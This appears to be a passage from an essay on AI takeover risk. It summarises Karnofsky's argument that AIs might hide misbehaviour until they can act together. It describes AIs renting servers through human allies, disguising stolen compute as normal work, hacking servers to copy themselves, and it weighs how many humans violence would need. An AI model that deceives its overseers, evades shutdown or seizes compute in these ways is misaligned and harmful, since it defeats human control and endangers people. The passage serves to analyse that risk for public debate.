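Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers, but he doubts this would be enough. He expects a large population of AIs to behave well until they can act together, like rebels who avoid hopeless attacks. In the meantime, they could rent servers through human allies or make it look as if a company's computers were doing their normal work. He also worries about a world with very few AIs, because a single one that broke into enough servers could copy itself and earn money to run more copies.

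This is a serious concern, because breaking into computers is one of current models' strongest skills. An AI with poor social skills might find it easier to steal computing power than to persuade someone to rent it. But the July agents only gained use of some outside computers, while the model kept running on OpenAI's machines. Hidden copies would need enough stolen computing power to run a large model for months without the owners noticing the extra load.

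Copies of an AI have no bodies, so they could replace hackers, planners and clerks long before they could replace guards or soldiers. At least 200,000 people took part in the murder of Europe's Jews, and even if an AI could have done the work of half of them, the killing would still have needed at least 100,000 people. A cyberattack on hospitals, by contrast, might need no human followers. An AI would need fewer people for physical violence if armies gave AI systems control of large numbers of armed drones, as Karnofsky thinks they may.
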